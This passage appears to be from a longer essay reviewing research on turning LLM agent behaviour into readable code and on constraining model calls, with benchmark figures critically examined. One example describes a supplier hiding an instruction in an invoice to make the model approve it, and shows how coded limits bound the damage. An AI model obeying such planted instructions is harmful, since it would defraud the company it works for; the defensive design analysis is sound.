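Jaber and Jaber (2026) tried to automate the whole process of turning an agent's behaviour into code. Their system, AUTO, records each step an agent takes and looks for a program that gives the same outputs. It first tries combinations of simple text operations. If none works, an LLM proposes code, and AUTO runs it on the recorded inputs and reports any mistakes to the LLM. AUTO can also train a small model, such as a decision tree, on the recorded answers. It accepts a program only if its answers agree with the agent's often enough to meet a preset standard.

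Jaber and Jaber first measured how much of the agent's work was repeatable. They counted a step as repeatable if they had recorded it at least twice with the same input and it had produced exactly the same output every time without an error. By this measure, 87.1 percent of 560 recorded steps were repeatable.

| Type of step | Steps recorded | Repeatable | Result of turning it into a program |
|---|---|---|---|
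| Sorting support tickets | 80 | 100% | Agreed with the agent on 40 of 40 inputs |
| Routing requests by policy | 80 | 100% | Agreed on 40 of 40 |
| Extracting fields from text | 80 | 100% | AUTO found no program |
| Inbox: classifying a message | 80 | 100% | Agreed on 40 of 40 |
| Inbox: setting its priority | 80 | 92.5% | Rejected, because the agent had contradicted itself on three inputs |
| Inbox: summarising it | 80 | 17.5% | Passed 17 of 40 checks, too few for AUTO to accept it |
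| Inbox: using a tool | 80 | 100% | – |

The overall figure depends heavily on which steps were chosen. Only one in seven was a summary, and almost all the others were repeatable. If half had been summaries, the figure would have been about 58 percent.

An exact match is too strict a test for summaries, so a second LLM judged whether each of the compiled program's summaries meant the same as the agent's. The program passed 17 of 40 checks (42.5 percent), well below the 80 percent required for acceptance. It had passed with 85 percent on a smaller set of 20 tickets. Jaber and Jaber think the program could handle the smaller set by memorising answers, but that this stopped working when the number of tickets doubled.

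### Repeatable steps and short rules

A step can be repeatable without having a short rule behind it. A lookup table of every recorded input and its answer would reproduce the recordings exactly, whatever the answers were. For example, the shop with the arbitrary returns policy always gives the same answer about the same product, but almost certainly no short program could reproduce its policy.

Much of the variation in a language model's answers comes from deliberately random choices between likely words. A developer can turn this randomness off, which makes nearly every step repeatable, including writing summaries, but doesn't make the model a shorter program.

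A task can also have a short program without being repeatable. A program that greets people with "Hi" or "Hello" at random isn't repeatable, but fits on one line. The 17.5 percent for summaries therefore doesn't prove that summarising has no short program. The failed checks are better evidence, though they may reflect AUTO's lack of a method for composing new text as much as the nature of summaries. AUTO certainly failed to extract fields because the agent's answers were records with several named fields, and its search had no operation for building a record. The LLM proposed code for the task that returned the same answer every time, and AUTO rejected it.

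A better test for a short rule is whether the program works on new inputs. Jaber and Jaber tested this on the routing task by holding back a quarter of the inputs. The program's output matched the agent's on 36 of 40 inputs, exactly the required 90 percent. But AUTO tests a program on every recorded input, so those 40 presumably include the 30 it had learned from, and all four mistakes may have been on the 10 new ones.

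### When an old program answers a new question

A compiled program also needs a way to detect inputs it can't handle. AUTO uses a guard that compares the short letter sequences in a new input with those in the recorded inputs. If the sequences are similar enough, the compiled program answers. Otherwise AUTO sends the input to a language model and can later use the model's answer to build an improved program.

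Jaber and Jaber tested this on a series of 300 support tickets in which new categories appeared at three points. With a loose guard, the compiled program answered 272 tickets, and 133 of its answers (48.9 percent) were wrong by the categories the researchers had intended. It filed security problems as bugs 32 times. These mistakes caused no error messages, and the system appeared to be running cheaply and well. A stricter guard lowered the share of wrong answers to 28.4 percent but made the series four times as expensive, because more tickets went to the model.

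The guard probably didn't cause all the wrong answers. In a third run, unfamiliar tickets went back to the original agent instead of a general-purpose model. The compiled programs now matched the agent's answers on 96.9 percent of the inputs it had already handled, but 53.8 percent of their answers still differed from the intended categories. The agent had used only three categories, while the tickets belonged to six, so turning it into code preserved its mistakes too.

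The third run cost 6.4 times less than Jaber and Jaber's estimate for asking the model about every ticket. The saving came partly from repetition, since the 300 tickets contained only 56 different texts. Jaber and Jaber built both the system and the benchmark, and they chose how often inputs would repeat. Each task had only 20 to 40 recorded inputs, and all the recordings came from one model. They say the experiment that matters is running AUTO on real traffic.

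### A payment request in 11 calls instead of 34

AUTO mostly compiles one step at a time. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, look for the order of steps that a whole errand requires. They worked with recordings from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in which an agent acts by sending requests, or *calls*, to the apps. Their system, TraceCompiler, is a set of instructions that an LLM follows:

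1. Group the recordings that seem to be of the same errand.
2. Remove calls that did nothing for the result, such as failed attempts.
3. Work out which of the remaining calls depend on one another.
4. Identify where each value in a call comes from, such as the user's request or an earlier call. Leave a value to an LLM at run time if choosing it takes judgement.
5. Write the program, or refuse if an action that can't be undone is still ambiguous.

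Repeated calls can be necessary or wasteful, so removing them takes care. An agent that searches for seven different songs needs all seven searches, but if it sends an identical request twice and ignores both answers, both calls can be removed. Requests for pages 0, 1 and 2 of one list should become a loop.

TraceCompiler treats call B as dependent on call A if B contains a value that could only have come from A. For example, logging in to the payment app Venmo produces a long access code, and a later request for money includes that code. Once TraceCompiler has ruled out every other source of the code, including the user's message, fixed settings, default values and all the other earlier calls, it records that logging in must come first. If another source remains possible, it marks the dependency as suspected and doesn't use it to determine the order. The AppWorld recordings make tracing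 values harder because they contain what the agent sent to each app but not what the app sent back.

The simplest alternative is to assume that each call depends on the one before it. On a large set of artificial travel dialogues with known dependencies, only 58 percent of the dependencies found that way were real. A simplified version of El Yadouni and Li's rule, which runs without an LLM, was right 93 percent of the time and found 94 percent of the real dependencies.

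That result is weaker evidence for the full rule than it seems. In the simplified version, ruling out other sources still left about eight possible calls on average, and most of the accuracy came from picking the most recent one. Picking one at random instead lowered accuracy from 93 percent to 40 percent. An LLM running the full version got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but El Yadouni and Li ran this test only once and did not publish the individual answers.

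The errand turned into a program was requesting money from someone on Venmo. Across three recordings, the agent made 34 calls, about half of them to read the apps' documentation. The program needs 11 calls for the same three requests if the user is already logged in.

El Yadouni and Li then withheld each recording in turn. They let the program find the recipient only by methods that appeared in the other two, and ran it on the withheld request. The program passed all seven of the simulator's checks on two of the requests and one of seven on the third, or 15 of 21 in total.

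All six failures had the same cause. The agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends in two recordings and in the phone's contacts in the third. With the third recording withheld, the program had no example of using the contacts, and the recipient wasn't among the Venmo friends. The program rightly stopped without requesting any money, but an agent would probably have checked the phone's contacts.

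El Yadouni and Li later found that searching the phone's contacts would have worked for all three requests, so the program didn't need both methods. Recordings show which route an agent took, but not which others would have worked. TraceCompiler had left the choice between the two address books to an LLM, which was sensible. For the test, El Yadouni and Li replaced the LLM with hand-written rules that suited these requests and translated the program into simulator calls by hand. The result of 15 out of 21 therefore measures their work as well as TraceCompiler's.

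TraceCompiler refused to write a program for a second errand, which involved the songs on a to-do list and a Spotify playlist. The agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, and the recordings used the same name for both actions, so TraceCompiler couldn't determine which one the agent had carried out. The two actions have opposite effects on the playlist, so refusing was the right choice, though an agent talking with the user could have asked which one they wanted.

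Across 56 recurring errands in AppWorld, El Yadouni and Li estimate that a program could skip about half of the calls an agent makes in a typical errand. They don't report how many of the 56 errands TraceCompiler could turn into a working program, though they call this the most important number for anyone thinking of using it.

Some of the skipped calls also protect the agent, because an agent that reads the documentation every time will notice when an app changes. El Yadouni and Li warn that a program without those calls might keep running after a change and silently do the wrong thing.

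### Games, where a model can write all the code

The best evidence that fixed code can replace an agent comes from games. In a chess competition between language models, 78 percent of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had the same model write a Python function that checks whether a move is legal. They ran the code in the game, returned its mistakes to the model and had the model revise it, about 15 times on average. The final versions allowed no illegal moves in test runs of 145 text-based games, including chess, checkers and blackjack.

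For 16 one-player games, Lou and colleagues also had the model write programs that chose the moves by themselves. The programs scored an average of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, a much more capable model than the one that wrote the code. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. This is how Skalse hoped his plan would work, although the lead is small, and GPT-5.2 scored higher in five of the games and lower in only three.

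Two-player games are harder because a good move depends on what the opponent might do next. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, handled this by having an LLM write a game's rules as a program, using a description and five recorded games. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to try out possible moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were new games the researchers had invented, so the LLM could not have remembered code for them.

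The method failed to learn gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring. After 500 attempts at correction, the program still got more than a fifth of the test situations wrong. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at the game only because Gemini also played very badly.

Specifying a game takes little code. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the necessary functions: one each for the legal moves, the result of a move, whose turn it is, the final scores and what each player can see. Games with hidden information need one more, which works out what might have happened out of a player's sight.

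No one could write most of these functions for the meeting room errand. The legal moves would include every email the agent could send. The result of a move would depend on how six colleagues react, and the score would depend on whether the manager is satisfied.

Games also give quick and reliable feedback. Lou and colleagues ran ten copies of each game at once for up to 1,000 steps, and the game immediately reported every illegal move. An agent that emails a client can't learn by trial and error in this way, because its mistakes could offend the client.

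Lou and colleagues excluded nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia, where players try to talk their way out of suspicion. Lehrach and colleagues left such games to future work.

Rare cases cause trouble even inside a game. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied programs that reproduce a game's rules perfectly in tests but lack one rule. He added a tiebreak to a small board game that decided only 2.5 percent of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent ones. If the rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that N test games all miss it is

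(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.025, 40 test games would miss the rule 36 percent of the time, and 200 games less than 1 percent of the time. A program that lacked the rule was right about more than 98 percent of the positions it considered during play, but the player using it won 40 percent of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with about 50 percent expected in an even match.

Showing the LLM more examples didn't solve the problem. In Aguilar Martín's tests, the models correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing one from recorded games, even when it came up in those games. He concludes that completing the written rules works better than adding examples. Completing the rules is easy enough for a game with a rulebook, but a developer who wants to automate an office task may have only recordings of it.

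### Fixed steps and free loops in software repair

Software repair falls between games and office errands in how much of it can be turned into fixed code. Tests can show whether a repair works, but bug reports are written in ordinary language and every program is different. Researchers have automated repair both with fixed sequences of steps and with agents that choose their own steps.

The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in popular Python projects. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that the agents of the time were needlessly complicated. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and an early mistake could affect everything that followed. Their system, Agentless, always goes through the same three phases. First, an LLM narrows the search from suspicious files to functions within them, and finally to the places to edit. Next, it writes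 several possible repairs. In the last phase, it writes tests that reproduce the bug, and ordinary code runs these along with the project's existing tests to select a repair.

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at an average cost of 70 cents each. That was better than any open-source agent at the time. A fixed sequence suits this task because nearly every repair requires finding the fault, changing the code and testing the change.

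A year later, agents had overtaken Agentless. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) lists results up to July 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked for clear descriptions and correct tests, according to SWE-bench's site. A later version of Agentless had solved 50.8 percent, an agent called SWE-agent 66 percent, and the best system 75.2 percent. These systems used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much the free loop contributed. Martinez and Franch found that no one design was consistently best.

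The SWE-agent team then made a much simpler version, mini-SWE-agent. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The loop takes about 100 lines of Python, and the team reports that mini-SWE-agent solves more than 74 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The team thinks this became possible because companies started training models specifically for such work in 2025. Earlier models needed more elaborate code around them.

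All these scores warrant some caution. Xia and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite contained the exact repair and another 10 percent lacked essential information. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be cleaner, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that models had seen some of its problems in training. Of the 138 problems the audit examined, at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark as flawed.

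Fixed sequences are still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a model for software repair with a version of the Agentless sequence. This version simplifies the search for the fault so that the model can put more of its reasoning into the repair.

By the definition used here, a program's length includes any network it calls, so a hundred lines of readable code that call a model are not the compact program that Skalse wanted. Someone who read the whole loop would learn that the model can run any command, but almost nothing about which commands it will run. A reviewer of Agentless can at least check the order of the steps and what the model receives at each one. The model still has to find the fault and write the repair, which are the parts that require understanding the bug report.

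## Programs that call a model only at marked steps

Agentless fixes the order of the steps but leaves the model a lot of freedom within each one. Developers can restrict the model much further by writing the whole *control flow*, the part of a program that decides which step runs next, as readable code. This code uses *model calls*, or requests to a model, only to get bounded results, such as a date, a category or a yes or no. AUTO and TraceCompiler look for steps that no longer need a model, whereas developers who use this design accept that some steps always will and try to make everything around those steps checkable.

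Such a program isn't compact, since it still calls a network. But its readable part may be only a few dozen lines long, and a reviewer can rule out many kinds of harm by reading it.

### Approving an invoice

Suppose a company wants a program to pay its suppliers. Only the two lines marked MODEL involve a language model, and sending an invoice to staff ends the program:

```
approve_invoice(document):
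  MODEL: read the supplier, order number and total
  if any of these is missing or malformed: send to staff
  look up the order
  if there is no such order, or it is already paid: send to staff
  if the order names a different supplier: send to staff
  MODEL: do the goods match the order? (yes, no or unsure)
  if the answer is not "yes": send to staff
  if total > value of the order, or total > $2,000: send to staff
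  if total + today's payments > $10,000: send to staff
  pay total to the supplier's account on file
  mark the order as paid
```

| Question | Can an auditor answer it from the code? |
|---|---|
| Does the program always check the order before it pays? | Yes |
| Can the model make a payment itself? | No, it can only return the requested values |
| Where can the money go? | Only to accounts on file |
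| How much can the program pay? | At most $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 a day |
| Did the model read the right total? | The code can't show this |
| Do the goods really match the order? | The code can't show this |

The limits hold whatever the model returns. If a supplier hides an instruction in the invoice telling the model to answer "yes", the program might pay for the wrong goods, but it still can't pay more than the order was worth or send the money to a new account.

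A careful auditor would also notice that two copies of the program running at once could both add up the day's payments before either had paid, and together pay out more than $10,000. The company would have to run one copy at a time.

Nobody can tell from the code whether the model found the right invoice total. Suppose a supplier takes $300 off a $1,900 order. If the model returns $1,900, every check passes and the company pays $300 too much. Auditors can only estimate how often this happens, for instance by comparing the model's answers with those of staff on old invoices.

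### What plain rules lose on real invoices

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how far a program can get on such work without a model. In their system, an LLM writes the program once. Automatic checks then scan for security holes and syntax errors, run the program on test data and compare its output with known answers.

Trooskens and colleagues first used a test of function calling, in which a program has to choose the right function for a request in ordinary language and fill in its inputs. The finished programs completed 384 of 400 cases, or 96 percent, without a model. Writing a program took about 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens per request, so a program breaks even after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552). The checks caught all 16 failures before anyone would have used the programs. The programs also gave perfectly consistent answers,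 but consistency was measured by repeating identical inputs, which doesn't test whether a program handles the same request in different words.

The next test used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of suppliers. One version of the program used only regular expressions, which are patterns such as "two letters followed by six digits". Another kept the order of steps in code but called a model to extract each piece of information.

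| System | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Code with model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model asked directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Plain rules therefore scored about 60 percentage points lower on key fields and 21 points lower on line items. They found only 10 percent of customer names and 9 percent of amounts. A person recognises a total whether the supplier calls it "Amount due" or "Please remit", but a pattern works only if its programmer anticipated the wording and the layout. Better patterns would probably have scored higher than 20 percent, so the gap may overstate the disadvantage of using rules.

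Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, which developed the system, so they have a commercial interest in their own design scoring well and plain rules scoring poorly. The time saving is less clear than it appears in the table, because retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised the average time for code with model calls to 10.3 seconds.

Even with a model, one key field in five was wrong. If errors were independent, all three fields in the approval program would be right only about half the time (0.8³). Some errors may be harmless differences in format, since the test required an exact match. But Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the form of a model's answer can't detect a plausible wrong value.

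Another example is a short program that decides whether a health insurer should pay for a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's record. The code then approves coverage for anyone with type 2 diabetes, and for anyone with a body mass index of at least 30 whose earlier treatment has failed.

The specification requires the body mass index to be between 10 and 100, but the main program checks the A1c, a measure of blood sugar that plays no part in the decision. A reader can spot this discrepancy in minutes, which is a good argument for readable control flow, although the missing check may be inside the extraction step. But if the model wrongly records a diagnosis of diabetes, nothing in the printed code will catch the mistake.

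Generated code isn't always this easy to read. The programs for function calling had an average complexity score, which roughly counts the independent paths through the code, of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. The automatic security check also missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, so it can't replace a human reader.

### Steps that the model cannot skip

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which experts write a procedure as source code, and the program calls a model only for tasks within it. The researchers tested the design on tau-bench, in which simulated customers ask an airline or a shop for refunds, exchanges and bookings, and the assistant must follow the company's policies.

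With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the design completed 77 percent of the shop tasks, compared with 69.2 percent when the same model chose its own actions. On the airline tasks it completed 56 percent, compared with 46. Qiu and colleagues give the averages as 67.7 and 57.6 percent, although the simple average of 77 and 56 is 66.5, so the average improvement is nine or ten points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model might gain less because it would probably follow the policies better by itself.

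Qiu and colleagues also added the parts of their design one at a time. The coded order of steps raised the average by only 1.1 points, while a double check added 11.7. In the double check, code intercepts an action the model proposes and prompts the model to reconsider it in light of the rules. The 1.1-point gain may reflect a change of model as well as a change of design. The comparison was supposed to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, but the two scores behind the gain are identical to those that the main results give for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison therefore may not show that the order of steps matters much less than the check.

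A later version of the work has better examples of what fixed steps can guarantee. One program diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. It has to take a snapshot of the memory, which briefly freezes the server, so the code doesn't take the snapshot until the server has stopped handling users' requests. Before the company added this condition, about six snapshots a quarter disrupted a server that people were using, and afterwards none did.

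The program is 332 lines long and calls a model at two points, to explain the fault and to suggest a repair. A person reviews every report. These figures come from the company's own operations, not a controlled experiment. The condition works because the code can't reach the snapshot without passing the check, whereas a model can skip the check even when instructed to do it first.

A program can also use a condition to avoid calling a model when there is nothing to explain. Qiu and colleagues' program stopped if it found no evidence of a memory leak. When they removed that condition, the model invented an explanation.

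Someone still has to know the procedure before anyone can write it as a program. On 30 simulated science tasks, programs that call a model only at marked steps completed 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for an agent with the same model. Both failed at growing plants and at some genetics problems, which required discoveries that no one could write into the procedure beforehand. Even for ordinary office procedures, work on some programs stalled until the people responsible resolved contradictions in the company's own rules.

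### When the order of steps emerges at run time

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps loops, branches and limits in code but lets the sequence of calls grow while the program runs. In one example, a program must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. An agent that keeps track of its own progress may skip the fifth page or fetch the first one twice. A three-line loop fetches each page exactly once, and the model only has to write the summaries.

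Qi and colleagues argue that an agent's errors in choosing the next step compound over a long task, and that better models can reduce this problem but never remove it. No such model can give a strict guarantee, but if errors are independent, a model that chooses each step correctly 99.99 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of getting 100 steps right, which is good enough for many jobs.

The same arithmetic applies to the calls inside a loop. If each summary is accurate 95 percent of the time, all eight will be accurate only 66 percent of the time, however reliably the loop runs.

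For less predictable work, the code can call a model to choose the next stage, then branch on the answer. The function for that stage can make more model calls. A search for security flaws, for example, can run as a loop in which the model chooses each step and the code limits the number of steps.

A reviewer can read all the prewritten functions in advance but can't know what order they will run in. If each of 15 steps can run any of three stages, there are 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million, possible sequences. The reviewer can still prove properties that hold for every sequence, such as that the program stops after 15 steps or that it runs the tests before saving any change.

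Qi and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary computer applications. They report a success rate of 86.8 percent in at most 15 steps, compared with 80.4 percent for the best rival, which was allowed 100. But their figure covers only three areas of the benchmark, while the rivals' overall scores appear to cover more. It is fairer to compare the results in those three areas with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model inside their agent:

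| Area | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | With LLM-as-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, although Qi and colleagues took the scores for the model alone from a public leaderboard instead of running both versions themselves. They accept that open-ended research and brainstorming may suit a self-directed agent.

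### Checking each step, and what the steps leave out

Dividing a task into steps lets developers find out which step failed. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought, a research organisation, used this to improve Elicit, its assistant for reading scientific papers. The researchers started with a two-step program that selected the most relevant paragraph of a paper and then used it to answer a question. They ran the program on papers for which the answers were known, looked at each step's output, repaired the step that had failed and tried again.

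| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

The placebo test had only 20 cases, so its percentages are rough. The results on questions about language processing are more convincing, because they test the method outside medical trials, where Reppert and colleagues developed it.

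Checking the steps showed which one needed repair, whereas the final answers alone would have shown only that the program was failing. In the test on participants' treatment, the program wrongly reported 51 times that a paper gave no information. In all 51 cases, the first step had selected a paragraph without the answer. When given the right paragraphs, the second step was correct 77 percent of the time.

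A plain rule that checked for a short list of keywords, such as "placebo" and "open-label", was 94 percent accurate at determining whether a trial had used a placebo, close to the 98 percent of the improved program with model calls. But a rule that took the first sentence containing one of these keywords described the placebo correctly only 10 percent of the time.

Splitting a task can also lose information. Suppose the model calls reduce a document x to a set of results s(x), and the code sees only those results. If two documents x and y need different answers but

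s(x) = s(y),

the program will give at least one wrong answer, however good the rest of the code is. Imagine two identical invoices, except that one has a note at the bottom: "Half of this is covered by your credit from March." The approval program asks for a supplier, an order number, a total and whether the goods match. The model can answer all of these correctly for both invoices, and the program will pay the full total both times, which is twice what the company owes on the one with the note.

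The programmer could add a field for credits, but would have to think of it first. XCON's developers had the same difficulty with unusual orders. LLM-as-Code runs a similar risk because it replaces each finished call with a one-line summary. That keeps later requests short, but the summary may omit a detail that only becomes important ten steps later.

Reppert and colleagues ran into this problem when a selected paragraph listed the groups in a trial without naming the trial. They had a model add the missing context in square brackets. With the same method of selecting paragraphs, the added context raised accuracy at identifying experiments from 55 to 65 percent. But it lowered accuracy at identifying the groups from 78 to 75 percent and at reporting adherence to treatment from 61 to 54 percent, because much of the added text was distracting.

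A task is easy to split when each part needs only a small, known portion of the material. Tasks like the conversation about the brother and his landlord are hard to split because any detail might change the meaning of any other.

However, splitting a question into parts can work better than asking everything at once. Reppert and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which models failed about 40 percent of compound questions even though they could answer every part correctly. Having the models ask and answer follow-up questions reduced these failures.

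### Whether the competence lies in the code or the model

Code around a model can improve its results so much that it raises the question of whether the code is the real source of the competence. Gary Marcus thinks it is in the case of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a file in its leaked source code with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He compares it to classical symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules that produced expert systems. In his view, Claude Code is better because it combines such code with a neural network, not because of scaling.

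The file is good evidence that Anthropic did not leave everything to the model, but it does little to show where Claude Code's competence comes from. A long series of conditions can handle errors or determine when to ask the user for permission without containing any knowledge of how to repair a program. To support his claim, Marcus would need to compare Claude Code with the same model in a much simpler program, which he does not do.

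mini-SWE-agent is closer to the test he needs, since its very simple loop was enough to solve most of SWE-bench Verified, flawed as that benchmark is. Marcus also calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", which makes it less likely that its design explains the tool's success.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, offers a clearer comparison. It reports scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model was tested in two *harnesses*, the programs that pass a model its inputs and carry out its actions. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

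| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Both runs used the same weights, so a developer who tested only the standard harness would have badly underestimated the model.

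The code clearly matters, but this is not evidence that it contains the competence, because Provider Adapter manages the model's memory and has no rules about any particular game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

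OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model was better than its score. But 38.3 percent is far below Astra's results with the same kind of memory, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's success. The comparison is rough because the models played different sets of games.

Some of Astra's behaviour does support Marcus's more general view that symbols are useful. The model kept notes in a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one of the mechanisms in a game. In a third harness, where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver and then added code for combat and moving guards. But Astra invented these symbols during the game, so no reviewer could have checked them beforehand.

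The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize stresses. So a near-perfect score on them is not evidence that a model with a good memory can handle every open-ended task, let alone that a short program could.

### How much a single call may return

Let R be the set of all results that a model call can return, and let g(r) be what the program does after receiving the result r. Reviewers who can't predict the model have to allow for every result in R. They can guarantee that the program has some property only if

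g(r) has that property for every r in R.

Allowing more results can therefore remove guarantees but never add any.

| What a call can return | What reviewers can establish from the code |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | What the program will do in either case |
| One of twelve queues | That a message never leaves the twelve |
| An amount of money | That a payment stays within its limits, but not that it is correct |
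| A free-text reply | Who receives the reply, but little about its content |
| Any computer command | Very little, unless something outside the program restricts the commands |

Dialogue systems such as CALM and Genie keep most of their calls near the top of this table, so reviewers can check when an address changes. A coding agent is at the bottom. Its developers can run it in a sealed-off copy of a computer, but the guarantee then depends entirely on how well the copy is sealed off.

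To keep R small, a programmer has to know in advance which results the task could need. "Yes", "no" and "unsure" are enough to decide whether goods match an order. But the woman whose brother has to leave his flat needs a reply in ordinary sentences. Once a call can return any sentence, the surrounding code can guarantee that the reply reaches her, but not that it is kind or true.
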